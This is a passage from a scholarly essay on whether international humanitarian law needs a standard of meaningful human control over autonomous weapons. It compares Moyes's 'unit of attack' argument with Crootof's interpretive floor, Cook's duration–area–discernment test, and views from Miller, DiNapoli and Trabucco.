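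Operators supervising a machine may also trust it too much or too little, and they react badly when a dull task suddenly becomes urgent. Heller would therefore replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from M. L. Cummings. Before the fighting starts, people would select a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. They would have time to think and be less tired, angry or afraid.

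Heller aims this criticism at a definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts. That definition requires full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Moyes's key elements require less, with a power to intervene needed only where a longer operation makes it necessary. Certification comes close to what Moyes means by control if somebody certifies each mission shortly before it begins, but it is very different if one certificate lasts for a whole campaign, because calm deliberation is of little use once the information behind it is out of date.

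Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, defend human control while granting, for the sake of argument, that machines may follow the laws of war better than people do. They argue that those laws permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never oblige them to. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, could lawfully have shot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, but chose not to. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target removes that choice, and could lead armies to use all the force the law permits, all the time, instead of using it selectively.

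Heller had already answered a version of this argument that relied on compassion. A bombardier at 25,000 feet has no chance to feel pity, he wrote, and about 90 per cent of soldiers will shoot when the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky can accept both points, because they are defending the possibility of choosing not to shoot, for whatever reason. The commander is a harder problem for them, because he or she also chooses whether to release an autonomous weapon and can set it to leave some lawful targets alone. But the commander cannot spare a particular person whom he or she hasn't seen. The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search for a broad class of people over a long time, and weak against a munition fired at a tank column under observation. It does identify a possibility that Jensen's clause-by-clause test misses, that a weapon could comply with all of Article 57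 and still make a war deadlier.

Shany and Shereshevsky find it difficult to say that existing law prohibits autonomous weapons without human control, and would prefer states to write a specific rule. Failing that, they look to human rights law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, warned that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the laws of war do not deal with this aspect of human dignity, so human rights law could fill the gap, as some scholars think it does for privacy in wartime. They admit that states may not agree, and that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their whole argument. Their view of existing law counts against Schmitt and Thurnher's side of the redundancy objection, because if two scholars who want human control cannot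 find a clear requirement for it in existing law, that law probably does not secure it.

Controllability, the last of the three candidates, concerns weapons that are lawful when they work but dangerous when they fail. Horowitz and Scharre note that a faulty autonomous weapon could attack a large number of wrong targets before anyone stopped it. Suppose two weapons each malfunction once in a thousand uses, but one carries a single projectile and the other can strike two hundred objects. They are equally reliable, but a failure of the second could do two hundred times the damage. A good weapon review would take this into account, so existing law offers some protection, but no rule caps the number of strikes between one human decision and the next.

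### Moyes's argument from the unit of attack

Moyes's own answer to the redundancy objection doesn't depend on how well machines perform. His 2016 paper for Article 36 argues from the structure of the law, and its reasoning has four premises:

1. The law of attack addresses human beings. A machine that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is running a process, not applying a legal rule.
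2. The law requires those human beings to make a legal judgement about each attack, in the circumstances at the time.
3. The law does not fix how far one attack may extend, how long it may last or how many objects it may include.
4. Autonomous weapons allow states to treat ever larger operations as a single attack, so that one judgement covers more and more.

He concludes that states need an explicit requirement of substantial human control. Without it, the judgement in the second premise could become so general that it protects nobody, even if no state openly breaks a rule.

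Moyes illustrates this with a group of fighting vehicles. If the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows about, a single decision to let a weapon strike each vehicle may be reasonable. He then asks what happens as the group spreads out. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten vehicles, and that every ten square kilometres also contain one civilian tractor that the weapon would mistake for a target. The weapon would meet the same ten vehicles however far they spread, but the average number of tractors it would meet rises from 0.1 in one square kilometre to 2.5 in 25 square kilometres and 40 in 400. The military aim has not changed, and the commander could describe all three operations as "an attack on the enemy's vehicles".

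Existing law plainly forbids the last of these if the commander knows about the tractors. The case is harder when the area grows and the commander knows less and less about what is in it. Moyes asks at what point the commander knows too little to make a reasonable legal assessment, and finds that the law alone does not settle this.

The first premise is secure. Heller, who disagrees with Moyes on almost everything else, also insists that autonomous weapons are tools. Jensen at one point includes the weapon among those who carry out an attack and bear responsibility for it, but he doesn't explain how a weapon could bear responsibility.

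Jensen's real disagreement is with the second premise. Moyes holds that a human must judge the attack on that specific objective at that time, and he calls programming a machine to make this judgement an "abrogation of human legal agency". Jensen could reply that a commander who uses a thoroughly tested machine to verify targets is doing everything feasible to verify them. The text of Article 57 doesn't rule this out, but it does support a weaker version of the premise, that some human must judge the attack as a whole before it begins. Moyes's argument needs only this weaker version, because such a judgement is worth less as the attack becomes wider.

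The third premise needs qualifying, because Additional Protocol I forbids an attacker to bombard several clearly separate military objectives as though they were one if they are in a town or a similar concentration of civilians. A commander therefore could not treat ten vehicles scattered through a city as a single target, but the rule leaves out much of the countryside. A defender of existing law could also adopt the ICRC's way of counting, which treats every engagement as a separate attack, so that nobody could count several engagements as one. A similar difficulty would remain, because the commander would be judging many attacks in advance, and the law doesn't specify how many or how far ahead.

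The fourth premise is a prediction. Article 36 (2015) had already warned the Geneva delegates that autonomy could expand the notion of an attack, and there is now some evidence for this. The ICRC (2026) reports that militaries have generally used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and often under supervision, but that the limits on locations and targets are loosening. Jensen himself mentions the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can circle a designated area for up to nine hours looking for radars. A broad definition of "attack" would be convenient for such weapons, though none of this proves that governments have redefined the term.

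The level at which a human judges also probably does not always matter. In an empty stretch of ocean, one judgement about a fleet of ten ships may protect civilians as well as a separate judgement about each ship. Moyes partly accepts this in his remark about land and sea. His argument is about what a judgement can take into account, and the size of the attack is only a rough guide to that.

Moyes concedes that he is not arguing that existing law straightforwardly implies "a very narrow constraint" on autonomous weapons. His argument needs this concession, because his standard would be redundant if the law already imposed a narrow limit. The standard would also have nothing to protect if the law required no human judgement at all. He holds that the law requires human judgement but does not specify how much one judgement may cover, which describes Article 57 more accurately than either redundancy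 claim does.

Moyes also thinks Jensen's safeguard is inadequate, because weapon reviewers apply the existing rules on attacks. If autonomy loosens the meaning of "attack", it also loosens the test reviewers use. That is why Article 36 wanted the principle it proposed in 2017 to be a specific legal duty, which reviewers would have to apply.

The argument shows that existing law leaves a gap, but not that "meaningful human control" is the only way to fill it. States could instead directly limit the area, the duration or the number of strikes that one decision may cover. Moyes claims only that his key elements would make states consider where such limits should lie. Minor (2023), in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, put Article 36's case to a British inquiry in similarly modest terms, telling the government that new law would be beneficial if it strengthened the application of existing law. A rule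 that set a maximum area for the commander of those ten vehicles would do that, even if it did not use the word "meaningful".

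## Would the standard work in combat? Crootof's floor and the military lawyers

A limit on area or time helps civilians only if soldiers can obey it without switching to worse weapons. Several critics doubt that soldiers could obey a rule of meaningful human control. They argue that a strict version would forbid weapons that armies have long used without controversy, including some that endanger fewer people than the alternatives. The objection succeeds against one well-known version of the standard, but that version did not come from Article 36.

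### A definition that forbids the catapult

In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the campaigning group whose definition Heller attacked, told the Geneva meeting that meaningful human control has three minimum conditions:

- Whoever commands the attack or operates the weapon needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack, and must be able to notice and respond to anything that has changed since the planning stage.
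- Somebody must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the target, on whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and on the likely incidental and accidental effects.
- There must be a means of suspending or aborting the attack rapidly.

Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fired weapons without a perfect, live view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. They also noted that someone who throws a rock has no power to abort the attack. They counted at least 30 countries with automatic systems that defend ships, vehicles or bases against missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for people to respond. People set the rules for these systems, decide when to switch them on, and watch them so that they can switch them off, but they don't approve each shot. Crootof adds that requiring active mental participation in these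 cases could expose troops to unnecessary risk.

The committee could answer that it meant its conditions only for autonomous weapons. That would exclude the catapult and the rock but not the defensive systems, which already select and attack targets without human intervention, as the ICRC (2016) said of some weapons in use. The committee could also deny that long use makes a weapon acceptable, since armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them. Even the defensive systems have a mixed record. Horowitz and Scharre mention in a footnote that American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 and killed the pilots. That is a good reason to supervise a Patriot battery more closely, but a poor reason to make an operator deliberate over every incoming rocket, because the rocket would land before the operator had decided.

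Horowitz and Scharre have a better argument than the list of old weapons. A definition of control that hardly any weapon has ever met cannot identify what is new about autonomy, because an artillery shell and a robot that roams a city for a week would both fail it.

These objections do little to weaken the position of Article 36, which in 2013 asked for "adequate" information. Horowitz and Scharre expressly preferred that word to the committee's "full". In its *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014), Article 36 wanted people to know how a weapon detects, selects and engages targets and what effects it has, all of which a commander can know before firing. In his 2016 paper for Article 36, Moyes accepts that commanders already work with "degrees of uncertainty" about what their weapons will do, and says that longer operations may need a power to intervene. A catapult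 crew that knows the weapon's range and has watched the wall could therefore meet his standard.

### Crootof's floor

Crootof agrees that control often helps civilians, since an operator with more control over a weapon is more likely to be able to take precautions. But she worries that states might put control first. She therefore proposes an interpretive floor, under which meaningful human control may add to the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, but no reading of it may conflict with them or weaken them.

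Her example is a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a human-piloted bomber. The bomber's crew can look at the target when they arrive and turn back if something is wrong, so the committee's three conditions favour the bomber. But the munition keeps the attacker's own people at a distance, and its accuracy lets them use less force. Suppose (the figures are invented) that either weapon would destroy the target, that the commander expects the munition to kill one bystander and the bomber four, and that the enemy has a one in fifty chance of shooting the bomber down. The rule on precautions favours the munition. A rule that put control first would require the bomber, despite three more expected civilian deaths and the danger to the crew, and Crootof's floor excludes that reading of control.

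This argument is convincing against the three conditions, but it is less relevant to autonomous weapons than it seems. A person normally chooses what a precision-guided munition will hit, so someone has judged the attack, and Moyes's key elements would allow it.

The floor may also leave the control standard with little practical effect. When an autonomous weapon and a more controlled one would achieve the same military result, the rule on precautions already requires the controlled weapon if it endangers fewer civilians and its use is feasible. If it endangers more, the floor prevents anyone from requiring it. The control standard would then affect the choice only when both weapons endanger civilians equally, so the redundancy objection would apply again.

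That reasoning assumes that the commander knows the risks and already has both weapons available. A control standard could require states to build weapons with a time limit or an off switch, which the rule on precautions does not. It could also cap the area that one decision covers, to keep the commander's judgement about civilians specific enough to be useful. Neither requirement need weaken the existing rules. Crootof herself expects the standard to be useful in legal reviews, as an addition to the existing prohibitions on weapons. The standard therefore does add something beyond the floor, but mostly before the battle, when states design weapons and set the terms of their use.

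Crootof is less clear about what happens when soldiers' safety and civilians' safety conflict. She would reject any definition that puts control first "at the cost of increased risk to soldiers and civilians", which could mean risk to both groups or to either. For example, an automatic gun might defend a base near a civilian air route. If an operator must confirm each target, a few more rockets will hit the base, but the gun is less likely to shoot down an airliner. If a risk to soldiers is enough to defeat a control rule, the confirmation requirement must be dropped, even though it protects civilians. The three rules that make up her floor do not support that result, because they mainly protect civilians, and soldiers' safety matters in deciding which precautions are feasible. The floor is easier to defend if it consists of those three rules alone, with no separate guarantee for soldiers.

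Crootof's floor applies only where more control would mean more harm, so it does not depend on autonomous weapons being more accurate than the alternatives. Her case for expecting this to happen often does depend on accuracy, but she writes only that autonomous weapons "promise" a new combination of distance, accuracy and lethality, which "may" reduce the risks. As Bo objected to Heller, there is no good baseline of human targeting errors to compare them with. A government that invoked the floor to escape a control rule should therefore show that its weapon would do less harm in that particular setting.

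### Cook's three factors

The floor limits how states may interpret the standard, but an officer cannot learn from it what the standard requires. Merel Ekelhof, whose F-16 example Jensen used, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the conditions in which armed forces must apply them. Some American military lawyers share her complaint but think they can repair the concept.

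Lieutenant Colonel Adam Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, finds the standard "something less than meaningful in practice" in *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), because nobody agrees on whether a human must approve each target or whether supervision or narrow instructions would be enough. Yet he wants a version of it in law, because he thinks autonomous weapons bring new dangers: they act faster than people can follow, their software is hard to predict, and enemies may hack it. He compares these dangers to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. One official inquiry found that an automated program set off the crash by selling in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, and that other firms' trading programs reacted.

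Cook would have reviewers assess three factors together, both when a state develops a weapon and when it deploys it:

- Duration is the longest time that could pass between the moment when a human can no longer abort or divert the attack and the moment when the weapon strikes.
- Area covers both the size of the territory in which the weapon may strike and its character, so that open sea counts for less than a few city blocks.
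- Discernment is how well the weapon can tell targets apart, and how much it must establish before it strikes. Cook means more by this than the legal rule of distinction, because he also wants weapons to discriminate among lawful targets and take account of the circumstances.

A weapon that does badly on one or two factors must do well on the rest. Cook applies the test to an anti-personnel landmine, the AMRAAM (an air-to-air missile that guides itself after launch), and a vessel the Pentagon's research agency was then planning, which would reportedly hunt submarines for up to 90 days without human contact.

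| Weapon | Duration | Area | Discernment | Result in Cook's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Practically unlimited | A few feet for one mine, but armies lay many over large areas | None: a soldier, a child or a goat can set it off | Likely to fail, unless soldiers lay it only where there are no civilians and later remove it |
| AMRAAM missile | Several minutes | Within roughly 100 km of launch, high in the air | Tracks the target that the crew designated | Does much better than the mine |
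| Submarine-hunting vessel | Up to 90 days | Potentially huge stretches of ocean | Unknown when Cook wrote | In between, depending on its design and orders |

The landmine shows why duration matters. Cook attributes more than 23,000 deaths in Afghanistan since 1979 to mines that Soviet forces laid during their war there. For the vessel, he suggests a smaller patrol area, narrower target criteria and regular contact with an operator, any of which would improve its result.

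Cook's definition of duration also deals with Horowitz and Scharre's example of a thrown rock. The thrower loses control of it for only a second or two, so the test does not need a general requirement that weapons be recallable. Cook also closes an obvious loophole by treating a supervised system as fully autonomous if it works too fast for its supervisor to intervene in practice.

The test misses some of what worried Cook. Two opposing swarms of drones could fight over a small area for a few seconds, each recognising the other's drones perfectly. All three factors would look good, even though this is the military version of the flash crash, in which the danger comes from machines reacting to one another. Cook also admits that lawyers could argue endlessly over how to score and weigh the factors, and that states would exploit the grey areas. He answers that proportionality is just as vague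 and that courts are used to balancing tests. That is fair, but two competent reviewers could still reach opposite conclusions about the submarine hunter.

### How Cook's factors compare with Moyes's elements

Moyes's 2016 paper already included two of the three factors, duration and area, with a similar allowance for the open sea. The third, discernment, corresponds roughly to his requirement that commanders know which objects a weapon will treat as targets. Article 36 published the paper before Cook's test and before Crootof's article, which cites it, so it is not a reply to either.

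Cook adds that one factor can make up for another. In the invented example of the civilian lorries, a weapon that searched a small area for six minutes met 0.01 of them on average, and one that searched a larger area for five hours met ten. If the first weapon strikes every lorry it meets and the second strikes only one in a thousand, each would hit 0.01 lorries on average. Cook's reviewers might reasonably treat the two weapons as equal.

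Moyes would have grounds to object. The figure of one in a thousand comes from tests, and may not hold in a place where the lorries look different. The commander's aims can also change within five hours, however well the weapon recognises lorries. Cook's factors measure how much a weapon could do wrong, but Moyes also cares about what the person who releases it knows. An AMRAAM does well in Cook's test, but Moyes would rightly say that a pilot who fires one at a radar blip without checking whether it is an airliner lacks the information needed for control.

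The factors therefore work better for applying part of the key elements than for replacing them. They are also easier to ask an engineer about, which matters a lot in the weapon reviews where both Cook and Article 36 wanted to use their tests.

### Control as responsible command

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Major Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, starts from the commander instead of the weapon. He observes that commanders have never controlled each pull of a trigger. They plan operations, set limits on them, train their forces and investigate what goes wrong. Miller defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to do these things responsibly. An autonomous weapon must therefore let commanders understand its abilities and limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least when and where it operates, and find out why it did something unexpected.

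He imagines an anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. Its commander could confine it to stretches of road far from any town, use it when there is little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Helicopters with human pilots could then support the infantry in the towns, where telling fighters from civilians is harder. To use the weapon nearer a town, the commander might also need to mark areas where it may not fire, or have a human supervise it.

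Supervision depends on a radio link, which the enemy may jam. This is a serious practical objection to any rule that requires a power to intervene. Miller answers that the commander should decide beforehand what the weapon does if it loses contact. It may continue only if the attack would be lawful without supervision, and otherwise it must stop. Roff and Moyes had already allowed another system to intervene, so an automatic stop would satisfy them. The stop creates a military disadvantage, because an enemy who learns of it can disable the weapon with a jammer, but a commander who finds that disadvantage too great can still use the weapon somewhere that needs no supervision.

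Miller thinks a commander might need only minimal controls over the anti-tank weapon if it made far fewer mistakes than people do, whereas Moyes thinks a human must judge each attack however well the machine performs. Miller's model is easier to reconcile with Crootof's floor, but it would let commanders relax control sooner as the technology improves.

Miller's argument is weaker on accountability. He disputes Crootof's claim that unforeseeable failures leave a gap. He argues that a failure can be unforeseeable only once, because commanders must then investigate it and may be criminally liable if they do nothing and it happens again. He compares such a failure to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. But complex software can fail in a new way each time, and the families of the first victims would still lack the remedy that Crootof's war torts were meant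 to provide. Command responsibility also makes commanders answer for crimes that their subordinates commit, and a machine cannot commit a crime. Miller's duty to investigate is still valuable, because it gives Moyes's demand for transparent technology a practical purpose. Miller concedes that a weapon can't be investigated if nobody can reconstruct its decisions.

### DiNapoli's case for adopting the standard

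In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), also a US Army lawyer, goes further than either of them and urges the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control by name. He thinks American practice already comes close to it. American diplomats say machines should carry out commanders' intentions, and he asks how a state could ensure that except through control. He would also apply the standard to software that picks out targets for people to consider, such as Israel's Gospel system. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software unless it is part of a weapon.

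DiNapoli defines control as generally meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" what a system does. People can exercise control when they design and test the system, operate it, or oversee it, and less control at one stage requires more at another. DiNapoli compares this to a father walking to a busy road with his own child and a neighbour's. The father has spent years teaching his own child to stop when told, but he may have to take the other child's hand.

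Article 36's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), which introduces Roff and Moyes's paper, also places control before, during and after the use of a weapon, so the stages themselves are common ground. It is more doubtful that extra control at one stage can make up for less at another. DiNapoli argues that people can still control C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, in its fully automatic mode, because it applies the judgement of the engineers who programmed it. This reasoning does little harm in the case of C-RAM, since somebody has also decided to switch it on at a particular base against a particular kind of threat. But it could also excuse a thoroughly tested weapon that searched for targets across a whole country for a month, which is very close to the position of Crootof's State Z, which thought programming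 was control enough. The father in the park can still see the road, whereas a commander cannot learn from testing who is in a village today.

DiNapoli also criticises the definitions of Article 36, the robot arms committee and the ICRC, though not Horowitz and Scharre's, for requiring an ability to intervene. He thinks this is unreasonably narrow and conflicts with the practice of the many states that use automatic defences. He is right about the robot arms committee. Article 36's list does include "a potential for timely intervention", but Moyes explains only that longer operations may need one. DiNapoli's objection to Article 36 comes from reading the list without the explanation, though Moyes invited it by leaving that condition out of the list.

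DiNapoli's reason for wanting humans involved is moral. He imagines an autonomous Reaper drone following enemy fighters through a city. It waits until they turn into a quieter street, then fires, killing them and several civilians. Had it waited one more block, no civilians would have been nearby. He supposes that the strike was lawful and suggests that a human might have waited. If the strike was lawful, the example shows that human control can achieve something above Crootof's floor, but it may not have been. If the drone could have predicted that the next block would be clear of civilians and lost nothing by waiting, the rule on precautions would probably have required it to wait. The example therefore supports DiNapoli's argument only if waiting carried some military risk, and in that case a human commander might have fired too.

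### Speed and the moment of action

Lena Trabucco, a visiting scholar at the US Naval War College, criticizes Article 36 more directly. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, she argues that its 2013 requirement of a "positive action" by a human operator would cancel the advantage of autonomy, which is that people can hand over tasks they do slowly and sometimes badly.

She is right if the operator must approve every target. But Article 36 required a human action to initiate an attack, and it accepted from the start that one attack might include several target objects. In Moyes's later account, that action is the decision to activate the weapon. An officer who switches on a ship's missile defences as enemy aircraft approach has met this requirement, and the guns may then fire at any speed.

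The political theorist Elke Schwarz, writing on an ICRC blog (2018), doubted that people could exercise meaningful control at all, given the limits of human cognition and the speed of these systems. DiNapoli answers that a conductor need not play every instrument to control an orchestra. The analogy addresses the amount of data but not the speed, because a conductor hears a wrong note in time to respond. Moyes has the better answer, which is to have people make the judgement before activation and to keep the operation short and confined enough for that judgement to stay sound. This works only if the officer can predict what the weapon will do, so it does not work for a system that even its designers cannot predict.

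Cook lists three situations in which an armed force might want full autonomy: when it must act very fast, faces a mass attack, or cannot communicate with its weapons. The key elements can accommodate the first two if the weapon defends a known place for a limited time. They are much harder to satisfy in the third if a weapon spends days deep in enemy territory looking for valuable targets and nobody can update it when the situation changes. A force that wants such a weapon will find Moyes's standard unworkable, but he meant to restrict this kind of use.
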